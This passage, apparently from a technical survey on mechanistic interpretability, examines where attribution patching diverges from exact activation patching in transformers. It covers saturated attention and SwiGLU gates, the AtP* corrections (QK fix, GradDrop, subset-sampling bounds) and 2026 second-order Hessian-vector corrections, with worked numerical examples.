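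When both factors start positive and grow, all three terms are positive, so the estimate has the right sign but is too small. When a patch takes both factors from positive values to zero, the true change is −ab, but the first two terms sum to −2ab, twice the correct amount. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) halves gradients at products during backpropagation, which would correct this last case but would leave an estimate of zero unchanged.

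Attention has the same product, because a head multiplies attention weights by values. When an earlier component changes both, attribution patching therefore also omits the product of the two changes.

### Which node to patch

A researcher can avoid some of these errors by patching a different point in the unit. If the node in the first example is the unit's output h, the estimate is the difference between the two stored outputs, 7.86, times the gradient of the metric with respect to h, −1. The result, −7.86, is the exact effect because the patch enters after the gate function and the multiplication. The next table shows which errors can arise inside a SwiGLU unit for each choice of node.

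| Patched node | Error from SiLU | Error from the product |
|---|---|---|
| Gate value g | Yes | No |
| Activated gate SiLU(g) | No | No |
| Second value u | No | No |
| Unit output h | No | No |
| Output of an earlier component | Yes | Yes |

All of these estimates can still be wrong because of nonlinear functions in later layers.

In an ordinary GELU unit, choosing the post-activation improves the estimate without changing what it estimates. In a gated unit, this choice does change what is estimated, because the output depends on both g and u. Suppose u is 2 on the clean prompt and 3 on the contrasting prompt. Patching only the gate value still has an effect of −7.86, while patching the output also brings in the new value of u and has an effect of −11.79. Patching only u has almost no effect (+0.003), because the gate is closed. Even with exact patching, the separate effects of g and u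 do not add up to the effect of patching the whole unit. The difference is the product term, 3.93.

A study of gated models must therefore define "neuron". *Weight Patching* (2026), which locates behaviour in a model's parameters, treats the gate and the value it multiplies as one neuron and uses their product as its activation. This is a natural choice for finding which units matter, but it can't distinguish a change in the gate from a change in the value.

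Patching unit outputs also doesn't correct the estimates for components further upstream. Suppose an earlier head raises the gate value from −8 to 4 and also raises the metric by 1 through a direct path. Its exact effect is 1 − 7.86 = −6.86. The gradient for the head still passes through the closed gate, so the head's estimated effect is 1 + 0.056 = +1.056. A researcher who scored unit outputs would find the inhibitory unit, but would still conclude from the head's score that the head raises the metric.

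This affects every component and edge whose influence passes through the MLP. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 units in each MLP layer. For an earlier head, the gradient adds up the paths through all of them, weighted by their slopes on the clean prompt. Units deep in the flat region contribute almost nothing, so the head's score mostly reflects units that are already active. If the head's main role on the contrasting prompt is to switch on a different set of units, its score barely reflects that role.

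When a gate value is patched, recomputing the unit exactly and then using the gradient from its output onwards would remove the error with almost no extra computation. This is the MLP counterpart of the QK fix. When an earlier head is patched, the same method would have to recompute every unit that the head influences, separately for each head. With several MLP layers in between, the amount of computation would approach that of exact patching.

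Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for MLP unit outputs, and for other nodes that aren't immediately before a nonlinearity, when averaging over many prompt pairs. This is consistent with the calculations here for the units themselves, but estimates for earlier heads may be less reliable because their effects may pass through many closed gates.

### Measurements in gated models

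No published work appears to compare attribution patching with exact patching at the gate inputs of SwiGLU or GeGLU units. The examples above follow from the formulas, but the frequency and typical size of such errors in trained gated models remain unmeasured.

The closest measurements come from models without gates. Kramár and colleagues tested only Pythia models, which use ordinary GELU units. Zhang and Wang measured individual pre-activations in Pythia and GPT-2 and found errors several times larger than for post-activations. They describe the same pattern as holding across SwiGLU and GeGLU models, but there they measured only attention heads in Qwen, Gemma and Llama and whole MLP layer outputs in Qwen, so neither study isolates a gate value.

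Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) come closer in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, where they patched every MLP neuron in three layers each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, all of which have gated units. But they don't specify whether a neuron's activation is the gate input or the product. Plain attribution patching had small errors on Gemma, which would be easier to explain if they patched the product, but small errors alone don't establish that they did.

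The evidence about patches further upstream is indirect. Nanda gave layer normalisation as one explanation for the poor estimates on the whole residual stream. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests this explanation by comparing the original GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation and another that received ordinary fine-tuning. Attribution patching was about equally accurate in all three when applied to the residual stream at different layers and positions, so the paper concludes that other nonlinearities probably cause the errors. Attention softmaxes and GELU units are the obvious candidates, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects, and it doesn't test gated units, which GPT-2 lacks.

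## Exhaustive comparison with exact patching: the AtP* study

The formulas for attention and MLP units show which errors attribution patching can make, but measuring how often these errors matter in a trained model requires exhaustive patching, which the method is meant to avoid. Kramár and colleagues ran these tests in 2024 on four open Pythia language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They describe their work as the first systematic study of attribution patching. They found two common kinds of false negative, one from saturated attention and the other from direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. AtP* modifies attribution patching to correct the first with the QK fix and the second with GradDrop.

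### Prompts and true effects

In Pythia-410M, the seven input tokens of the Barcelona prompt give 10,752 attention nodes and 688,128 MLP-unit nodes. Measuring each node's true effect takes a forward pass, so the study used short prompts and only five sets of prompt pairs.

| Prompts | Pairs | Nodes in the main cost comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona and Beijing | 1 | MLP units |
| A name-completion sentence | 1 | Attention |
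| Two unrelated passages of ordinary text | 1 | Both |
| Name completion with six names | 120 | Attention |
| Choosing "a" or "an" before an object | 100 | MLP units |

Kramár and colleagues expected the first two pairs to isolate a clear circuit, which might make them unusually easy for a linear approximation. They used the unrelated passages to test whether the method depends on such careful matching, and found it only somewhat less effective there.

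### Missed queries and keys

Kramár and colleagues ranked every attention node in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona pair by the absolute size of its true effect and by the absolute size of its estimated effect, then plotted one rank against the other. A perfect method would put every node on the diagonal. Plain attribution patching produced many false negatives far from the diagonal, especially among queries and keys.

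They also coloured each query and key by the largest change that patching it caused in any attention weight. Many of the missed nodes had large changes, as expected if saturation caused the misses. The colours show only a correlation, but recomputing the softmax while changing nothing else removed most of the false negatives in this plot, which is much stronger evidence that the softmax caused them.

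### The QK fix

For a patched query or key, the QK fix reruns only the attention softmax and uses the gradient from there on. For queries it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store the queries.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the keys and attention weights, and backpropagate to get the gradient of the metric with respect to each attention weight.
3. For each head and position, combine the contrasting query with the clean keys and apply the softmax. This gives the weights w′ that the head would have after the patch.
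4. Multiply each change in weight by its gradient and add the results.

estimate for the query at i = Σⱼ (w′ᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ) × ∂M/∂wᵢⱼ

In the earlier three-position example, a new query changed the scores from (6, 0, 0) to (6, 2, 5). The metric was linear in the head's output, so the gradients with respect to the weights are simply u = (0, 3, −1). The softmax gives weight changes of −0.2737, +0.0107 and +0.2629, and therefore

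estimate = (−0.2737 × 0) + (0.0107 × 3) + (0.2629 × −1) = −0.231

This equals the exact effect. The plain gradient gave +0.0024, with the wrong sign.

Keys need more work because many queries can read each one. The simple method recomputes the softmax of every such query for every patched key, and the number of operations grows with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the fact that a patched key changes only one score per query. Take one query whose clean weight on position j is p, and let Δ be the change in its score on j. The new weight is

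p′ = σ(log(p / (1 − p)) + Δ)

All the other weights keep their proportions, so p′ determines the whole new set. Write gₖ for the gradient with respect to the weight on position k, and ḡ for the average of these gradients under the clean attention weights. This average needs computing only once per query. The query's contribution to the estimate is then

(p′ − p) / (1 − p) × (gⱼ − ḡ)

and the estimate for the key is the sum of these contributions over all the queries that can read it.

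For the earlier key with two readers, the contributions are −0.880 and +0.099, which add up to the exact total of −0.782. The plain gradient gave +0.097. The first reader's contribution must be computed carefully because its clean weight is 0.9997, so the formula multiplies a fraction of about −2,600 by a difference of 0.0003. With stronger saturation, 1 − p would round to zero, so the published algorithm works with logarithms.

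Applying the fix to all queries and keys adds less compute in total than two forward passes. It needs no extra backward pass, because the ordinary one already computes the gradients at the attention weights.

The QK fix leaves two sources of error. It still uses a linear approximation from the attention weights onwards, so later layers can distort the estimate. It also applies only when the patched node is itself a query or key, so an earlier head that acts by changing a saturated query has a gradient close to zero. The fix can therefore rank a saturated query at the top of the list and the head that controls it near the bottom.

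### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

A component's direct effect on the logits and its indirect effect through later components can have opposite signs. Suppose patching away a suppressing head raises the metric by 1.00 directly, but a later head takes over most of the suppression and lowers the metric by 0.90, so the total effect is 0.10. In the next table, we assume the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly and vary only its estimate of the indirect effect.

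| Estimate of the indirect effect | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% too small | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Exact | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10% too large | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| 20% too large | 1.00 | −1.08 | −0.08 |

Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the head's estimated total effect to a tenth of its true value. The sign changes once the overestimate passes 11%, which is the total effect divided by the size of the indirect effect (0.10 / 0.90). At 20%, for example, the suppressing head appears to support the answer.

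This can happen without any saturated function. A relative error in the indirect effect becomes nine times larger when measured against the total effect, so the ordinary curvature of GELU or softmax can be enough to cause it. Self-repair creates the conditions for this because later components offset most of the patch's direct effect.

### GradDrop

GradDrop looks for such cases by removing one route at a time. For each of the model's L layers, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This removes every path through the layer and leaves the other paths unchanged. They then combine the L estimates:

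GradDrop score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ |estimate with one layer dropped|

The sum has L terms, but the term that drops the component's own layer is zero. Dividing by L − 1 therefore leaves a component's score unchanged if it has only a direct effect.

Suppose the suppressing head is in a model with 24 layers, and its whole indirect effect, estimated at −0.99, runs through one later layer. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect, 1.00. Dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 layers gives 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 22 × 0.01) / 23 = 0.053. This is only about half the true effect, but it is about five times the plain estimate, so the head ranks higher.

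The same calculation for a 12-layer model gives 0.10. When the cancellation involves a single layer, only one of the estimates GradDrop averages reveals it. A deeper model has more estimates to average, so GradDrop raises the score less.

An appendix to the study gives informal reasons to expect few side effects. Most components' effects depend on only a few later layers, so most terms in the sum equal the ordinary estimate and the score can't fall far below it. The score can rise to several times the ordinary estimate only if different paths cancel considerably. But Kramár and colleagues rely mainly on their experiments, in which GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

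GradDrop takes one backward pass per layer, all from the same stored activations. Reusing intermediate results roughly halves the number of passes. The method takes far less compute than patching every node, but many times as much as plain attribution patching.

The direct evidence for cancellation comes from MLP units in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona pair, where GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most serious false negatives. For each rescued unit, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of its direct effect by the size of its total effect, which gave ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median ratio among units with any direct effect was 0.77, and the head in the example above has a ratio of 10.

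At a ratio of 12.2, an error of 8 or 9% in the indirect effect is enough to reduce the estimate to zero. At 5.35, it takes an error of 16 or 23%, depending on whether the direct effect has the same sign as the total. Errors of this size are plausible for a linear approximation through several layers. The unit with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths. GradDrop can expose that kind of cancellation too, but the ratio provides no evidence of it. The evidence for cancellation as the cause therefore comes from only two units and one pair of prompts.

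GradDrop doesn't correct flat gradients. The head from the earlier example raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 7.86 by opening a closed gate, so its exact effect is −6.86. Its plain estimate is +1.056. Dropping the MLP layer changes the estimate to 1.00, and dropping an unrelated layer leaves it at 1.056. None of these estimates includes the −7.86. In a 24-layer model, the GradDrop score would be 1.05.

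### Scores without a sign

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the sign of an effect may be of interest but focus on its size. This makes their results much less informative about inhibition. If a component has a true effect of −0.23 and an estimate of +0.23, the rank plots don't show the sign error because both values have the same absolute value. The study tested whether a method finds the important components, so it doesn't report how often estimates had the wrong sign or how close they were to the true effects in size.

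Of the two corrections, only the QK fix produces a signed estimate, which a researcher can read before taking an absolute value. GradDrop averages absolute values, so the final AtP* score is never negative and doesn't show whether a component supports or suppresses the answer.

A researcher could keep GradDrop's separate signed estimates. With a 20% overestimate in the cancellation example, dropping the compensating layer gives +1.00 and dropping an unrelated layer gives −0.08. This disagreement is a useful warning of cancellation, but the researcher still has to patch the component to learn that the total effect is +0.10.

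The study also drops signs when it combines prompt pairs. It averages the absolute estimates, whereas the paper defines the true contribution as the absolute value of the average effect. If patching a head raises the metric by 0.5 on half the pairs and lowers it by 0.4 on the rest, the average absolute effect is 0.45, but the average effect is only 0.05. With signed averages, small errors on individual prompts could push such a head's estimate to almost zero, for the same reason as with cancelling paths. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but the resulting score doesn't show that the head raises the metric on some pairs and lowers it on others.

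To see how common such heads are, Kramár and colleagues calculated a cancellation ratio for nodes on the 120 name-completion pairs:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

It is 0 if all of a node's effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. For the head just described, it is 0.89. The AtP* paper reports that cancellation across prompts is frequent, but it does not test how many false negatives its way of averaging prevents.

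### The cost of finding the largest effects

The main comparison is of how many forward passes each method needs to find and verify the K nodes with the largest true effects. The total includes the passes used to make the estimates and those used to verify nodes until all K are found. An ideal method that started with the true ranking would need exactly K passes. This measure depends heavily on the worst false negative among the top K.

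Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with four methods that use no gradients. One patches nodes in random order. Another patches random subsets and infers each node's effect from the results. The other two patch groups of nodes, one using fixed groups and the other nested groups, and then search the groups with the largest joint effects. Attribution patching outperformed all four, and AtP* improved on it. Finding only 90% of the top nodes took much less compute than finding all of them, which indicates that few important nodes were ranked very low.

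How much each correction helped depended on the prompts. The QK fix helped with attention nodes on single pairs and on the larger set of name-completion prompts. GradDrop was most useful on single pairs. Near-perfect cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so a node that attribution patching misses on one pair often has a larger estimate on another, and averaging over pairs recovers it. On a summary measure that gives similar weight to small and large values of K, GradDrop sometimes made the method look worse, because its extra backward passes took more compute than it saved.

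Kramár and colleagues recommend full AtP* for single prompt pairs, and only the QK fix for attention nodes over many pairs. The QK fix alone preserves the sign of each pair's estimate, if the researcher stores it before averaging.

These conclusions come from one model family and a small number of prompts. Kramár and colleagues didn't check whether AtP* recovers circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. They also published no official code, according to Zhang and Wang, who describe GradDrop differently in their own version of AtP*. Later results reported for AtP* therefore don't always come from the same method.

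### Bounding the largest missed effect

Even with both corrections, an important node can still rank low. Kramár and colleagues provide a statistical test for how large a missed effect could be, which requires far less compute than patching every remaining node.

Each trial chooses a random subset of nodes, including each one with a small probability such as 1%, and patches the whole subset at once. After many trials, the researcher compares two averages for every node, the effect in trials that patched the node and the effect in trials that did not. The other nodes contribute about equally to both averages, so the difference estimates the node's own effect:

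estimate = average effect with the node patched − average effect without it

The calculation assumes that the effects of different nodes roughly add up. If pairs of nodes interact, the estimate for a node shifts by the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions with other nodes. Suppose that patching a node alone does nothing because a backup node takes over, while patching both lowers the metric by 3 more than their separate effects. At an inclusion probability of 1%, the estimate for the first node is −0.03. The test therefore gives results close to those of exact single-node patching, and it misses most of the redundancy that single-node patching misses.

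To obtain a bound, the researcher sets aside the K nodes with the highest AtP* scores, which exact patching can check, and considers the rest. For each remaining node, a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, asks whether the data rule out an effect of size θ or more. The smallest θ they can rule out is approximately

bound for one node = |estimate| + t × standard error

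where t depends on the chosen confidence level. With an estimate of 0.02, a standard error of 0.01 and many trials, the 99% bound is 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.043. Four times as many trials would halve the standard error and lower the bound to 0.032 if the estimate stayed the same.

The bound for the whole remainder is the largest of the individual bounds. Testing thousands of nodes doesn't require a stricter confidence level, because the test rules out a large missed effect only if it can do so for every node. The t-test assumes the trial results are roughly normal and not skewed. This tended to hold in the results Kramár and colleagues inspected, though they suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, may be more reliable.

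They demonstrated the test on nodes outside the top 1,024. In one example with a large false negative, the bound reached that node's true effect size fairly early. In another, which had no large false negative and used many prompt pairs, the bound kept falling as they added trials. Each trial can use a different pair, so the test took much less compute in this second case than verifying 1,024 nodes on every pair.

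The estimates from random subsets use no gradients, so a saturated softmax or closed gate doesn't make them miss an effect. They also have a sign until the researcher takes the absolute value, so with enough trials they could show whether a missed component raises or lowers the metric, although the study uses them only to bound the size of the effect.

### Other metrics and the other patching direction

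Kramár and colleagues also compared true and estimated ranks on name completion in Pythia-12B for metrics other than their usual log probability, including the logit difference. They concluded that the method isn't sensitive to the choice of metric. They note that the logit difference has the drawback of depending on which wrong answer the researcher chooses for the comparison.

The direction of patching mattered more. When the researchers inserted clean activations into the contrasting run, AtP* ranked nodes notably less well on the 120 name-completion pairs, and they had no satisfactory explanation. For queries and keys, saturation in the patched head can't be the reason, because the QK fix recomputes that head's softmax in either direction. Flat regions in later layers could be the reason, since the gradient now comes from a different prompt, but the researchers didn't test this. The result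 is a reason to be cautious about applying the study's findings to work that patches in this direction, as Nanda's original post did.

### Corrections for layer normalisation and edges

Kramár and colleagues work out two extensions in the appendices but don't measure their accuracy on a language model. One treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant during the backward pass, as Nanda suggested. They analyse it with a toy model that only rescales a vector to length 1. If the clean vector is (1, 0) and the replacement is (0, 1), the true output is (0, 1). The fixed scaling factor predicts this correctly, while the ordinary gradient predicts (1, 1). But if the replacement is (1.2, 0), the true output remains (1, 0), as the ordinary gradient predicts, and the fixed factor wrongly gives (1.2, 0).

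In this model, holding the factor fixed generally helps when the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart and often hurts when they are close. It is therefore more promising for patches to the whole residual stream than for patches to single heads or MLP units, which change only a small part of the stream.

The other extension applies AtP* to edges. For an edge from an earlier component into a query or key, it estimates how the component's new output changes the attention scores, recomputes the softmax with those scores, and uses the gradient from the attention weights onwards. This corrects the estimate for an edge from a head to a saturated query that the head controls, whereas the node version leaves the head's own estimate uncorrected.

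The correction takes much more compute for edges, because every earlier component produces its own set of scores. The formulas in the appendix imply that, for edges into queries and keys in Pythia-2.8B, it increases the number of multiplications by a factor of about 50 for a 100-token prompt and about 96 for a 1,024-token prompt.

A similar correction for edges into MLP units uses a linear estimate only for the change in the unit's pre-activation, then recomputes the unit's output exactly. When the nodes are single units, this adds almost no computation. The appendix doesn't cover gated units, but the same idea would extend to them by updating both g and u before multiplying. In the earlier example where a head raised both from 0 to 3, this would give the exact effect, −8.57, instead of 0.

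Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of the edge version. Paths that cancel in a component's total score often run through different edges, so they can already be detected from separate edge estimates, and the extra backward passes would take a lot of compute. Without GradDrop's absolute values, each edge estimate also keeps its sign.

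## Comparisons with exact patching in 2026: second derivatives and learned corrections

AtP* targets two specific failures, and its final score has no sign. In June 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed a more general correction that keeps the sign. It uses the second derivative of the metric to estimate the error in an attribution score, without needing to know which function caused the error. They compared the results with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In October, Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes both June authors, tried a simpler method called Guided-AP, which patches a few components exactly and uses the errors found there to correct the other estimates.

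### The second-order correction

The first term that attribution patching leaves out of the Taylor expansion is ½ δᵀHδ. Zhang and Wang obtain it without building H, the matrix of second derivatives. The first-order estimate is a single number, so they differentiate it again with respect to the activation, holding δ fixed. This gives the vector Hδ, a Hessian-vector product (HVP), and its dot product with δ gives the missing term:

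HVP estimate = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For one component, this takes one forward pass and two backward passes. The remaining error can grow with the cube of the patch's length, so the correction can make the estimate for a long patch worse. The multi-step version therefore divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes both derivatives at the start of each:

multi-step estimate = Σₖ [∇M(aₖ)·δ/K + δᵀH(aₖ)δ/(2K²)], with aₖ = a + kδ/K and k = 0, …, K − 1

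The bound on the error falls with the square of K, and the cost rises to 2K backward passes per component.

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score compares it with the first-order estimate:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a)·δ|

The estimate should be accurate when R is far below 1, but when R is near 1 or above, the missing term is large enough to change the estimate's size or even its sign. The threshold for flagging a component is usually 0.3.

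For a single patched key and a linear metric, R reduces to ½|Δ| × |1 − 2p|, where Δ is the change in the attention score and p is the clean attention weight. Saturation shrinks both terms of the ratio by the same factor, so R stays large when the gradient is tiny. For the key whose attention score falls from 8 to −2, R is 5.0, which is a clear warning. But at p = ½, R is 0 for any Δ, even when the first-order estimate is far off. If the log-odds rise from 0 to 10, attribution patching predicts that the attention weight will rise by 2.5, but it rises by only 0.5.

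### The correction on the earlier examples

The next table shows the results of applying the correction to patches from the two mathematical sections. The metric is again linear in the output of the head or unit, and full attention to the patched key raises the metric by 1.

| Patch | Exact effect | First-order | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, score from 8 to −2 | −0.880 | −0.003 | −0.020 | −0.950 |
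| Key, score from −2 to 8 | +0.880 | +1.050 | +5.048 | +0.921 |
| Query, three positions | −0.231 | +0.002 | −0.014 | −0.214 |
| SwiGLU gate from −8 to 4 | −7.86 | +0.06 | +0.35 | −7.80 |
| Same gate with ReLU instead of SiLU | −8.00 | 0 | 0 | −4.80 |
| Gate and second value both from 0 to 3 | −8.57 | 0 | −4.50 | −8.49 |

For a saturated key, a single step makes the estimate six times larger, but it is still 44 times too small. In the other direction, the plain estimate was 19% too large, and the correction makes it 5.7 times too large. The query's estimate gets the right sign but is still 17 times too small.

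For the SwiGLU gate, the earlier calculation showed that one step makes the wrong-signed estimate worse. More steps correct it, but not steadily. The unit's output actually rises by 7.86. Three steps give an estimate of 11.0, which is 40% too large, and six give 7.95.

The correction works best on products, because the missing term ΔaΔb is second-order. In the earlier example, where the activated gate rose from 0.5 to 3.5 and the second value from −1 to 2, adding this term changes the estimate from +1.5 to the exact effect, −7.5.

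A ReLU unit that is off has zero first and second derivatives, so local derivatives can't show that its estimate is wrong. Zhang and Wang assign an infinite reliability score to any estimate of exactly zero, so they would flag the ReLU gate in the table, but a one-step correction would then add nothing. Components further upstream usually have other paths to the output, so their estimates aren't zero and this rule doesn't apply. The head that raises the metric by 1 directly and also opens the SwiGLU gate has an exact effect of −6.86, an estimate of +1.056 and a second-order term of +0.289. R is therefore 0.27, just under the threshold, so the estimate passes as reliable despite having the wrong sign. With a ReLU gate, R would be 0.

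### Errors by node type

In their broadest comparison, Zhang and Wang used factual prompts and made each contrasting prompt by replacing one early token with a random one. The metric was the log probability of the correct next token. The table gives the median relative error over all components and prompts.

| Model | Patched node | Attribution patching | One HVP step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
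| Pythia-410M | MLP post-activation | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-410M | MLP pre-activation | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Pythia-410M | Whole residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Head output | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Whole MLP layer output | 45.6% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Head output | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The results for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-2.8B are similar. Zhang and Wang also tried more natural pairs, such as swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, which are closer to the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. On these pairs, the correction reduced the average error for heads by 54% in GPT-2 Small and 59% in Pythia-410M.

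The head figures cover only patches to a head's output, which bypass its own softmax, so saturation there cannot cause any error. The low error of 4 to 7% therefore doesn't conflict with the false negatives that Kramár and colleagues found among queries and keys, which Zhang and Wang didn't patch.

The size of the patch also affects the accuracy of the estimates. Zhang and Wang patched single features of the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, using directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network. The uncorrected estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9996 or higher. Estimates for patching the whole stream in the same model had a median error of 42%.

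### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang's figures for MLP units contradict their conclusion that most of the error arises downstream of the patch. For pre-activations, most of it arises at the unit's own GELU. Exact patching gives the same effect for a unit's pre-activation and post-activation, so the two gradient estimates differ only in whether the gradient passes through that GELU. Passing through it raises the median error from 4.3% to 35.2% in Pythia-410M and from 6.2% to 35.4% in Pythia-2.8B.

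Zhang and Wang base their conclusion on a comparison of two curvatures. They found that the second derivative of the metric with respect to a pre-activation was 2 to 66 times larger than the second derivative of the activation function, f″(z), and that the two had almost no correlation. Using ½f″(z)δ² as the correction gave errors above 750%. But the chain rule for a unit with output h = f(z) is

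d²M/dz² = M′(h)·f″(z) + M″(h)·f′(z)²

The first term, the local contribution, multiplies f″(z) by M′(h), the effect of the unit's output on the metric. M′(h) differs between units in size and sign. If it is −0.01, a correction based on f″(z) alone is 100 times too large and has the wrong sign. We would expect leaving out M′(h) to produce the weak correlation and the huge errors, so they don't show that the local term is small.

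Patches to head outputs, whole MLP outputs and the residual stream don't go through a nonlinear function of their own, so all of the error must arise later. Saturation may still be the cause, because later layers contain attention softmaxes and switched-off MLP units.

The second-order term reduces the error for post-activations by only 2 to 7%. Zhang and Wang say this is because the response is nearly linear after the unit's own nonlinearity. This explanation fits poorly with their claim about downstream curvature.

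### Typical heads and the most important heads

Median errors reflect the typical head, which has a small effect. To get a measure closer to what researchers need, Zhang and Wang took the five heads with the largest exact effects on each prompt, averaged their absolute errors, and divided by the range of the exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | GIM |
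|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 75.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |

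On factual prompts in Pythia-410M, attribution patching has an error of 4% for the typical head but 69% of the range for the five most important heads. One HVP step removes about 72% of the typical head's error but less than 5% of the error for the top five.

On name completion in Pythia-410M, a single step raises the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. The patches there are so long that the second-order term overshoots, as it does for the key that moves from −2 to 8. Adding a third-order term also failed. Three or more steps bring the error below that of attribution patching, but the error stops falling after about ten.

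Curvature does not easily explain this levelling off. The gradient summed along the whole path from one activation to the other equals the exact effect, so the error should approach zero as the steps get smaller. Zhang and Wang also tested integrated gradients, which approximates the same sum by averaging the gradient at points along the path. On the factual prompts, integrated gradients gives 63.9% for Pythia-410M and 40.6% for Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as five HVP steps. On names in Pythia-410M, it gives 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35.

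Two approximations of the same sum agree with each other and disagree with the measured effect. Unless the metric jumps between the sampled points in both methods, something other than the linear approximation causes the disagreement, perhaps a small difference between the patch Zhang and Wang measured and the one they estimated. They don't discuss this. In Pythia-410M, only about 5 of the 69 points on factual prompts clearly come from the first-order approximation, so the largest figures in the table are weak evidence about saturation.

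The choice of measure also explains their contradictory results for GIM, which changes how gradients pass backwards through certain functions. GIM lowers the median head error in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6% over 20 prompts, but raises the top-five error in 12 of the 13 model and task combinations they tested. It can bring the many heads with small effects closer to their true values while moving the few largest ones further away. Because GIM also rescales gradients, comparing absolute values may be unfair to it. But it also ranks heads worse, finding fewer of the most important ones than attribution patching in 26 of 27 comparisons.

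In the same 20-prompt comparison, a method labelled AtP* lowers the median head error from 4.4% to 2.9%. This is Zhang and Wang's own version, which they describe as linearising the softmax in the backward pass and suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes under the patch. The original AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly and drops gradients one whole layer at a time. Its QK fix would not change the score of a head's output, and its GradDrop step would take 24 backward passes in this model, whereas Zhang and Wang list one for their version. The 2.9% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the original AtP* would be.

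### Head L4H11

The clearest single correction concerns head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, on 50 name-completion prompts. Zhang and Wang describe this head as detecting repeated tokens.

| | L4H11's effect | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| One HVP step | 0.404 | 12 |

Attribution patching leaves the head off a shortlist of 20, and the correction adds it. The reliability score is (0.404 − 0.174) / 0.174 = 1.32, well above the threshold. The corrected estimate is still only 53% of the true effect, so the higher-order terms matter as well. The head sits early in the network and influences the answer through later layers, but Zhang and Wang don't identify which later function flattens the gradient. Their rankings use absolute scores, so the example shows an error in size, but we can't tell whether the sign is also wrong.

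The correction raises the share of the true top 20 heads that appear in the estimated top 20 from 95% to 100%. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changes, because attribution patching already orders most of them well. On another GPT-2 task, where the model must complete a year with a later one, five steps raise the share of the true top five heads found from 70% to 83%.

The study also shows why a head's role needs checking separately from its score. One of its figures labels L10H7 as supporting the correct name, although McDougall and colleagues found that this head suppresses repeated tokens.

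Better scores for components don't guarantee better circuits, so Zhang and Wang also scored edges and tested the resulting circuits on a public benchmark, using six combinations of model and task. The benchmark measures how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers, with edges chosen by signed score, and how far the circuit deviates from the full model's behaviour, with edges chosen by absolute score. The five-step correction beat plain EAP on both measures in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, the names task in Gemma-2-2B, it recovered more of the performance but deviated further from the full model.

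### How well the reliability score works

Zhang and Wang checked the reliability score on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates, including 89% of those with a relative error above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged estimates had an error that large.

These figures also imply that about 16% of the estimates had a relative error above 50% (0.36 × 0.40 / 0.89). An estimate with the wrong sign has an error above 100%, so at most about 16% of the estimates in this sample had the wrong sign. The actual share could be far lower, and Zhang and Wang don't report it.

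In the proposed workflow, a researcher runs attribution patching on every component, flags the unreliable ones and corrects only those. On name completion in GPT-2 Small, this gave 91% of the full improvement with 26% of the compute. But the score's numerator is the correction itself, so once a researcher has computed R for a component, adding the correction takes no further compute. The 26% figure appears to leave out the compute needed for the scores. The workflow makes more sense if the researcher computes one Hessian-vector product for every component, then runs several further steps or an exact patch on the flagged ones.

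### The cost of a correction and of an exact patch

The Hessian-vector products for all components can share the forward pass and the first backward pass, but each component needs its own second backward pass because a combined product would include interactions between components. Exact patching needs only one forward pass per component, so the correction takes at least as much compute, and five steps take several times more.

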